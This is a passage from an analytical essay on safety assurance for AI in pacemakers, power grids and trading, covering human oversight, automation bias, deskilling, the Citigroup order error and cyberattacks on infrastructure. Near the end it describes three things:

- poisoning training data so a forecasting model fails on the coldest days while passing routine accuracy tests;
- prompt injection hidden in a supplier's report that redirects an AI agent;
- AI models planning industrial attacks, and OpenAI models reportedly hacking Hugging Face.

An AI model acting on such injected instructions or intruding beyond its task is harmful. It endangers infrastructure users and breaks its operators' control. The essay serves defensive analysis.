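Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses claiming the required tiny accident probabilities are often wrong, and that dishonesty isn't the main reason. An honest team can leave out a hazard because nobody thought of it. The calculated probability then covers only the hazards the team listed, and the chance that the list is incomplete may be thousands of times higher than that probability.

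A company can reduce the bias by paying a separate team to try to prove that the system is unsafe, and by recording every objection with the reason for rejecting it. For the insulin pump, that team might start by looking for a single fault that could make both sensors give wrong readings. This is a better use of a safety case than adding favourable tests, though the team can still miss the same problems as the designers.

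### Evidence that would settle the question

For devices made in large numbers, regulators could compare the failure rates companies claimed before release with the rates measured afterwards. If 50 products in a row met their claims, that would be evidence that the assessment method works. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed an experimental test of the related idea that confidence in software's freedom from faults can support predictions about its future operation.

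Even a perfect record would leave some doubt. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next attempt a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success, or about 98% after 50 successes. The record also helps only if the next product resembles the earlier ones, so the success of 50 pacemakers with fixed rules would be weak evidence that the first one with a learned controller will succeed.

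Regulators could get some evidence sooner by testing the assessors. Engineers could plant 20 realistic faults in a copy of a system, including a few in its specification, and count how many the assessors find before approving it. If the assessors missed five, their claim of a 10<sup>-9</sup> failure rate would not be credible.

Grid operators would need to pool their data. A hundred control centres using the same version of a model would accumulate 876,000 hours of operation in a year. With no dangerous failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3.4 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour, which is within the SIL 1 band. But all hundred would share the model's faults, and operators would learn little from a year of mild weather about how the model behaves in an extreme heat wave.

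## Can a person or a simpler fallback take over in time?

If nobody can show beforehand that a system almost never fails, safety depends more on what happens after a failure. All four views rely on someone or something taking over, such as a simple controller, a physician who reviews an AI's prescriptions or staff who can run the pumps by hand. Whether a person can take over depends mostly on how much time they have.

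### How much time there is

| Setting | From fault to serious harm | Time for a person to notice and act | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, dependent patient | About 10 seconds to fainting | Longer than the patient has | None, so a backup must keep pacing |
| Trading firm | Minutes | 14 minutes at Citigroup in 2022, 45 at Knight Capital | A halt, though the firm keeps its positions |
| Power grid, fast cascade (Spain and Portugal, 2025) | Less than 90 seconds | Longer than the cascade lasted | Load shedding or separation, if it suits the fault |
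| Power grid, slow overload (Ohio, 2003) | About an hour after the first line failed | Up to 30 minutes under the rules, but the dispatchers didn't notice | The same |

A power grid appears twice because the same control room can face both kinds of failure. In 2003, dispatchers had enough time to act but lacked the information. In 2025, even well-informed dispatchers would have been too slow once the cascade began. No single rule about human oversight would have worked for both failures.

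### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why people struggle to take over from machines. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator has to step in when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. This takes more skill than normal running, but an operator who only watches gets out of practice.

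Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has to act on very little information.

People find it almost impossible to keep watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect the faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and FirstEnergy's dispatchers didn't notice in 2003. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

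A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a valve slowly clogs, for example, the controller opens it wider, and the flow looks normal until the valve can't open any further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

She recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, training them on simulators. But trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so they should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

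Bainbridge also gave a rule for choosing between a person and an automatic fallback. Manual shutdown is reasonable if the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

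Her paper argues from older studies, mostly of process plants and aircraft, and doesn't measure how large these effects are. Recent experiments with AI in medicine give some numbers.

### Following bad advice

Sánchez reviews several of these experiments in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The suggestions were always right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

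The AI was pretend, it made errors far more often than AI in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller in a real clinic. Readers might take more care with real patients, but they might also trust a system more if it were wrong only once a month.

A missing warning can mislead people too. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large share of AI errors, but the readers' mistake resembles the one FirstEnergy's dispatchers made when their alarms stopped.

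Training may not be enough to prevent this. Another trial gave language-model advice to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which wrong advice was similarly harmful whether physicians thought it came from AI or from a human expert, so part of the problem is how people take advice in general.

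### Loss of skill

Over-reliance is a problem while the AI is running, but a fallback to manual control also depends on how well people work once it stops. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. After that, doctors had the AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

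The 19 doctors, who averaged 28 years of experience, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

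The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of examinations, with and without AI, had nearly doubled to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

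A later trial found no lasting loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
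| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. The study had no control group, some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and the measure leaves out small polyps. But the result for experienced doctors is hard to reconcile with a permanent loss as large as the drop in the Polish study.

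Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Even a temporary effect could weaken a human fallback, because people who take over during an outage have just been using the AI, as the Polish doctors often had. Budzyń and his co-authors have since called their study hypothesis-generating. It is a good reason to measure the effect elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is or that AI caused it.

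In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits seem worthwhile, but practice alone may not be enough, since the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. Practice with feedback on what they missed might work better.

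### Dispatchers with AI advice

There is much less evidence about power grids, where AI mostly advises on problems that develop slowly. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a dispatcher who monitors the network at five-minute intervals and ideally plans for overloads a few hours ahead. The AI recommends an action, with its expected effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for more information or look for a better option.

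TenneT, a Dutch grid operator, has put a tool of this kind, GridOptions, into a control room. It suggests ways to prevent overloads within the next 24 hours. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who used it. All eight completed the tasks, though four asked for some help, and their trust in AI averaged 69 out of 100. Three operators, two of them chosen because they had done especially well on the tasks, also rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and reported almost no workload.

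Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test didn't include poor advice or a stressful situation. The test shows that dispatchers can use the tool, but not that they would notice when it was wrong. The tool's design may help them notice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, says that GridOptions presents evidence for and against several options so that operators have to weigh them instead of just accepting or rejecting one.

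### The Citigroup order of 2 May 2022

Trading has a much better documented case of people and automatic limits facing the same mistake. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

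The trader checked the total, but a data feed had failed and the software used −1 as the price. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. Most were "soft blocks", which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all with one click, without having to read them. According to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were "hard blocks", which a trader can't override. A last confirmation box gave the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

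| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended sale | | $58 million |
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the next system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold on exchanges | | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order by value without anyone having to understand the mistake. The rest got through because the blocks applied to each company's shares separately, with a limit of $2 billion, and the average order was about $1.3 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the whole basket, set at $4 billion by 2022. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order. London had only a soft block at $100 million, and because of the missing data its warning didn't show the basket's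 value.

Citigroup began selling at 08:56:40. At 09:07 the trader looked at a separate risk system, saw a large and growing position that made no sense, and went back to find the error. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts. At the average rate of selling, Citigroup would have sold about $350 million of shares in those last three and a half minutes. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it almost £62 million.

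The loss would probably have been far larger if the algorithm hadn't been set to spread its sales over the whole day. This setting was meant to get a better price, but it also gave the trader time to notice the problem.

The monitoring teams did worse than the trader. One team was on leave, and the team covering for it failed to act on 284 alerts about oversized orders while it was busy with clients asking why the market had fallen. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had fixed it.

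A hard limit works even if nobody reads a warning, understands it and stops, but someone has to set the limit sensibly and keep it up to date. In the volatile markets of March 2020, Citigroup had loosened a limit that automatically suspended trading in a share after a large price move, raising the threshold from 5% to 15%. It didn't review the change until after the error.

### Why most alarms are false

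Citigroup's warnings were mostly correct, but there were too many of them about one mistake. Monitoring for rare faults usually has the opposite problem. If *p* is the share of checks in which a fault is present, *s* the share of faults the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose a model checks a grid every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and a dangerous condition is present in 10 of those checks. The model catches 95% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. It would average 9.5 real alarms and about 1,051 false ones a year, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Dispatchers would get about three alarms a day but a real one only every five or six weeks, so they would soon, and reasonably, expect any given alarm to be false.

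For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. Adding a second monitor with the same accuracy is often easier. If the two make mistakes independently and the system sounds an alarm only when both agree, false alarms drop to about 11 a year, while real cases caught fall only from 9.5 to 9. The improvement could be much smaller if the monitors share a sensor.

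The Epic Sepsis Model was in use at hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that in a study of 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Individual doctors couldn't see these error rates because they dealt with the alerts one patient at a time.

### What a supervisor needs

Naming a person to supervise an AI system does little by itself. The person also needs enough time to act, so no one can supervise a pacemaker's individual pulses or a cascade like Spain's. A design can sometimes provide that time, as Citigroup's algorithm did by accident. Designers could, for example, limit how much an AI may change in the first ten minutes.

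A supervisor also needs information from outside the system being supervised. The Citigroup trader found the error on a separate risk system after the order screen had shown a false total.

Supervisors must be able to overrule an AI in practice as well as on paper. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, told the Science Media Centre that experts may find it less risky to agree with the AI than to defend a mistake they made by overruling it. Managers could reduce this pressure by asking people to give reasons for accepting important recommendations as well as for rejecting them. Managers also have to pay for regular practice without the AI and keep the number of alarms low enough for staff to investigate each one. If they won't do this, their safety calculations should assume that the supervisor will catch none of the AI's errors.

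### The case for leaving people out

One argument for automatic fallbacks is that even a well-supported supervisor makes mistakes. A person caused the Citigroup error, dismissed the warnings and failed to read the confirmation box, while the hard blocks worked as designed. A person can also make a good system perform worse. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Involving the physicians seems to have removed most of the model's advantage.

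That trial used six written cases with the relevant facts already gathered, whereas a dispatcher in an emergency may not know which facts are relevant. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more generally that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their usual solutions, such as procedures and automation, would work without that variation. At Citigroup, for example, the trader realised that a number made no sense before any of the monitoring teams had raised the alarm.

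Removing the operator doesn't remove human error either. Bainbridge points out that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems. An automatic fallback, such as Boston Scientific's Safety Mode, repeats any error in its design every time it runs.

I think Bainbridge's rule is still right. When harm comes within seconds, the fallback has to be automatic, and people should put their effort into designing and testing it. When there are minutes or hours to respond, hard limits should stop the errors that someone has foreseen. A hard limit would have handled the Citigroup error better than any supervisor. But nobody can write limits for errors they haven't foreseen, so a person with separate information should look for those.

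### Tests that would settle it

A pacemaker's fallback has to keep the heart beating in patients who depend on pacing. Manufacturers could play recorded heart and muscle signals from thousands of patients into a device in its backup mode and measure the longest pause in pacing. They could then record every switch to the backup in real patients and how well the backup paced afterwards. A backup that never paused for more than a couple of seconds in either test would be strong evidence for the runtime assurance view.

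The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its trading systems separately and never checking how an order flowed through all of them. A firm could send absurd orders through a complete copy of its systems, without warning the staff, and record how much would have reached an exchange. Running the same orders with only the hard limits in place would show how much more the staff stop.

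Grid operators would need simulator trials in which dispatchers randomly receive good advice, bad advice or none. The trials should measure how often dispatchers catch the bad advice, how long they take and how many simulated customers lose power. After a year of daily use, the operators should repeat the trials with the AI suddenly switched off. TenneT had only eight users, so several operators would have to pool their results. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the AI4REALNET project has already prepared 12 test scenarios, 62 performance measures and programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks. If dispatchers caught nearly all the bad advice in time to act on it, human review could count as a safeguard for slow problems. If they missed half of it, operators would need hard limits on what anyone can do on the AI's advice.

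## What deliberate attack changes

Dispatchers who catch half of an AI's ordinary mistakes might catch none that an attacker has designed to look right. Most evidence about safety comes from accidents and random tests, and it may not hold against an attacker.

### Why failure rates lose their meaning

When engineers use failure rates to predict reliability, they assume that faults and unusual inputs occur by chance. Suppose two power lines feed a city, and each fails once a year and takes four hours to repair. If the failures are independent, both lines will be out together about once in 1,100 years. An attacker who gains control of both lines can disconnect them at the same time, and can choose to do it on the coldest evening of the winter.

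A program that responds dangerously to one input in a billion will pass almost any random test, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. Proofs are more reliable than random tests against an attacker because they also cover malicious inputs, but the attacker can still make one of their assumptions false, for example by faking a sensor reading.

Nobody can measure the rate of attacks the way engineers measure wear in a battery. Ten years without an attack is weak evidence that the eleventh will be safe, because a war or a new tool can change attackers' plans within weeks. Attackers also respond to defences by moving to a weaker target.

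An intrusion can happen without a human attacker. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

Attacks on laptops and on controllers also differ in what the attacker wants and in what the owner has to do afterwards.

| | Compromised laptop | Compromised controller |
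|---|---|---|
| Usual motive | Money, from fraud, stolen data or ransom | Ransom, or sabotage for political or military ends |
| Effect | Lost or exposed data | Patients lose treatment, customers lose power, or equipment breaks |
| Recovery | Erase the machine and restore a backup | Keep the process running some other way while checking or replacing equipment |

### Pacemakers and defibrillators

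In 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues tested the security of an implantable defibrillator that had been on the US market since 2003. *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* describes several radio attacks they found. According to *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008), the effects included revealing the patient's name and diagnosis, turning off therapies and inducing fibrillation, a chaotic and potentially fatal heart rhythm.

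Halperin and colleagues tested a device in a laboratory and considered the risk to patients low. In *Hacking Medical Devices*, Schneier quotes them as saying that they knew of no patient harmed by such an attack and that nobody should refuse an implant because of their work.

Locking out strangers is harder on an implant than on a laptop. If a patient collapses abroad, a doctor who has never met them may need to change the implant's settings at once, and the patient could die if a password kept the doctor out. Security checks also use battery power. Denning and colleagues suggested that patients wear a small device that makes the implant ignore unknown equipment. Doctors could remove the device in an emergency, but an attacker could also remove it.

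In August 2017 the FDA announced a security update for about 465,000 Abbott (formerly St. Jude Medical) pacemakers in the United States. Nextgov's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017) quotes an outside expert who called it the first such recall to affect implanted devices. An attacker could have drained the battery or changed the pacing, but nobody had reported any harm. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) says the attacker would have needed to be highly skilled and near the patient.

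Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During that time, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reproduces the FDA's announcement, which gives the malfunction rates from earlier updates. The last column shows how many malfunctions those rates would produce across all 465,000 devices.

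| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old version reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| Programmed settings lost | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

Updating everyone would therefore have disabled about 14 pacemakers to remove a risk not known to have harmed anyone. The FDA left the decision to doctors and patients. For patients who depend on pacing, it suggested doing the update where staff could provide temporary pacing and a replacement device. This precaution makes a failed update much easier to survive, though no less likely. An attack could happen at home, with no such help nearby.

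US law has since made security a condition of selling many new devices. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, manufacturers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet must do the following when they apply to the FDA:

- submit a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
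- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems are secure
- provide regular updates, and faster ones for critical vulnerabilities
- list the device's software components, including open-source ones

These requirements don't apply to devices authorised earlier unless the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new submission. Many older implants that don't meet the requirements will stay in patients for years.

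### The attacks on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), one company lost 30 substations for three hours, and operators had to switch to manual control. Power came back quickly, but the control systems took much longer to recover. Two months later, all three companies were still running "under constrained operations", according to a US government alert quoted by Tripwire (2016).

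The second attack, in December 2016, caused a brief blackout at a single substation in Kyiv. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls the attack's direct effects unimpressive compared with what its software could have done. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, by the industrial security company Dragos, argues that the blackout was only the first step of a more ambitious attack, citing a failed attempt to disable protective relays.

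If Dragos is right, the second attack shows that dispatchers who restore power by hand still depend on the relays. Without the relays, the same kind of quick recovery that limited the damage in 2015 could have damaged equipment. The relays involved no AI, so keeping learned components out of safety functions would not have protected them.

### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplied heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy. The grid operator lost remote control of the wind and solar farms, but they kept producing electricity. Security software blocked the attack on the heating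 plant.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that the attackers had also hit a smaller plant, which heated the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Operators responded so quickly that customers didn't lose heat, but investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

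The harm stayed small because the wind and solar farms could run without outside instructions. Losing control of them might have mattered more on another day. In April 2025, for example, Spanish dispatchers would have been in an even worse position if they had also been unable to give orders to dozens of plants.

Investigators still disagree about who was responsible. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska blamed a group with links to Russia's Federal Security Service, while Dragos and the security company ESET blamed a different group with moderate confidence. Lee (2026), who runs Dragos, names that second group as ELECTRUM in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, and also holds it responsible for both Ukrainian attacks. Either attribution is worrying for other countries, because Lee's would mean that a group with ten years of practice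 has started attacking grids outside Ukraine, and CERT Polska's would mean that a group with no publicly known history of destructive attacks has begun to carry them out.

### What the NERC CIP standards require

North American utilities must follow NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. Utilities first rate their computer systems as high, medium or low impact. The standards cover systems whose loss or misuse could affect the main grid within 15 minutes. For high- and medium-impact systems, the main duties include:

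- controlling every connection into the protected network, with more than a password for remote access
- training staff and checking their backgrounds
- looking for new security patches at least every 35 days, then installing them or planning another remedy within 35 more
- reporting attacks, and testing the plans for recovering from them
- managing the risks from suppliers

The standards set fewer requirements for low-impact systems and mostly exclude local distribution networks. The companies that lost power in Ukraine in 2015 were distribution companies, and many of the Polish wind and solar farms would probably count as low impact or fall outside the standards. Small sites face lighter requirements because losing one matters little to the main grid. This reasoning depends on sites failing separately, but the attackers in Poland hit 30 of them on one day.

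A utility can comply fully and still leave a known vulnerability open for about 70 days, or longer if it plans another remedy. That delay may have been a reasonable compromise when attackers needed months to prepare.

### What learned components add

An attacker can manipulate a learned component's inputs to cause errors in its output without breaking into the component itself. Suppose a model adds 1,000 meter readings, each off by one unit. If the errors are random, most of them cancel and the total is typically off by about 32. If an attacker makes every error point in the same direction, the total is off by 1,000. Each false reading is small enough to pass as ordinary noise, so a model that handles noisy data well can still be easy to manipulate.

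Markets already have this problem, because a trading model that reads order books or news gets some of its inputs from people who profit when it is wrong. Navinder Singh Sarao misled other traders about supply by placing fake orders, without breaking into their computers. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes.

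Attackers can also poison the training data. For example, an attacker could alter old records so that a retrained demand forecasting model, usually off by 2%, predicts 30% too little demand on the five coldest days of the year. Its average error over the year would rise only to 2.4%, so a routine accuracy test would probably not reveal the change. Engineers who tested the coldest days separately would find it, but a clever attacker would pick a condition that nobody tests.

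A third weakness is that an AI agent built on a language model can't always distinguish its instructions from the other text it reads, so an instruction hidden in a supplier's report could change what it recommends or does. Filters catch some of these instructions, but it is safer to assume that some will get through and to restrict what the agent can do.

The risk of attack favours runtime assurance, because a fixed limit on a dose or a line's loading works the same way whether the AI made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. But the limit does not help if the attacker can change it or falsify the reading it depends on. AI security tools can be targets too. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that Saman Zonouz's laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can trick AI systems. Zonouz warns that some AI tools meant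 to protect a grid can give attackers new ways into it.

### What AI adds to attackers' reach

Industrial systems have had some protection because few people know how a particular water plant or substation works, and learning it takes time. AI may be removing that protection. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports on tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32%. The best foreign model with freely available weights succeeded in 36% of attempts, compared with 5% for the best American one.

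Frenos, which sells protection against such attacks, did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low scores reflect a lack of ability or a refusal to help. The tests covered planning, but a real attacker would also have to get into the network and make the plan work on real equipment. On the other hand, Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its chief technology officer thought better tools could raise the scores. The results are good evidence that expertise is becoming less of a barrier, but they don't show how many more attacks will succeed.

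More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August that hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of them have a commercial interest in the warning because they sell the AI, the defences or both, but they also know better than most what the newest models can do.

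### Devices that outlast their cryptography

Laptop owners can respond to faster attackers by installing updates faster. This is much harder with a device that has to work for ten or twenty years. A hospital can't easily take a scanner out of use, and a utility may have to wait for a planned outage to update a relay. Some devices also lack the memory or processing power for newer security software.

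Cryptography is the most difficult part to replace. A manufacturer usually uses a secret key to add a digital signature to each update, which its devices can check. If the mathematics behind the signature turns out to be weak, someone without the key might be able to forge one and attack the devices through a fake update. A device with the signature check built permanently into its hardware would then need replacing.

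This possibility became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

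Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has said publicly which cryptographic methods are affected, or whether the weaknesses reduce their strength or break them completely. It is therefore unknown whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that pacemakers or relays rely on.

Even without those details, some devices would clearly be hard to change. NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for protecting national security systems, warned three days earlier that the parts of a device that check signatures may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. *Critical Medical Devices Unable to Support PQC Transition* (Coker, 2026) describes a survey of 2.5 million devices at more than 50 healthcare organisations, in which the security company Forescout looked at the software used for secure remote access.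 That software could support a move to post-quantum methods on half of the ordinary computers, but on only 16% of medical OT and 6% of other connected medical devices.

A June 2026 executive order requires the US government's most important systems to use quantum-resistant digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). A pacemaker implanted today with a 12-year battery will still be running in 2038.

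Buying devices that use the new methods may not be enough either. Johnson also reports that a separate Anthropic paper described theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, though not serious enough to stop their use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the real measure of readiness is the ability to change algorithms. This seems right for a device that will last 20 years, even though the spare memory and processing power for later algorithms cost money and may never be needed.

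### Defences and their costs

Isolating a controller protects it from distant attackers but also cuts it off from people who could help. A pacemaker with its radio off can't alert a clinic to a failing battery, and a wind farm with no outside connection can't respond when grid operators need it to reduce its output. One-way connections, which the December 2025 guidance for operational technology favours, are a good compromise for equipment that only has to report data, but they don't work for equipment that must also receive commands.

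Signed updates let owners fix vulnerabilities without letting strangers change the software. They don't help if the manufacturer makes a mistake, as CrowdStrike did, or if someone steals its signing key. Testing an update on a few devices first helps in both cases, but leaves the others vulnerable for longer.

**Manual operation** has the best record of the three. It restored power in Ukraine, and staff who acted quickly kept homes warm in Poland. It requires enough trained people on site, which is expensive, and AI often appeals to owners as a way to reduce staff. Lee recommends keeping the ability to run without AI, and I think the Ukrainian and Polish cases strongly support this. But people can't pace a heart by hand for long or react in time to stop a cascade that lasts seconds.

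AI also helps defenders. Zonouz's laboratory combines AI with knowledge of how grids work to detect attacks in near real time. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that US officials use AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on each other. Defenders have some advantages because they can examine their own designs and repair a fault before anyone else finds it.

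Defenders lose much of the advantage of finding flaws with AI if they can't install the repair. A laptop maker can send out a fix within days of an AI finding a flaw, while fixing the same flaw in an implant may require hundreds of thousands of clinic visits. AI could therefore make consumer software more secure while leaving older medical and industrial devices further behind.

### Testing against an opponent

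The most useful test would give a skilled team complete control of the AI in a full copy of a system and ask the team to cause harm. If the team controlled a grid's AI for a month without managing to overload a line or cut off a customer, that would be strong evidence that the limits around the AI work. The owners should then repeat the test with the team starting outside the network and free to attack the sensors and the limits as well. A single successful attack would show that the protection is inadequate. If the team failed, that would show only that it couldn't defeat the protection in the time available, so owners would need to bring in new teams regularly and give them the latest AI tools.

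Researchers could measure how much AI helps attackers by having similar teams attack the same isolated test plant, some with AI and some without. If beginners with AI did as well as experts without it, regulators could no longer count on a shortage of expertise to protect small utilities.

Recovery is easier to measure. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a June 2026 statement urging leaders to make sure their controls "will perform during a real incident". A utility could disconnect its control network without warning the staff on duty, then record how long they take to regain control and how many customers would have lost power. Implant manufacturers could publish how many of their devices can still receive updates, how long a fix takes to reach 90% of patients after a flaw is found, and how many devices fail during the update.
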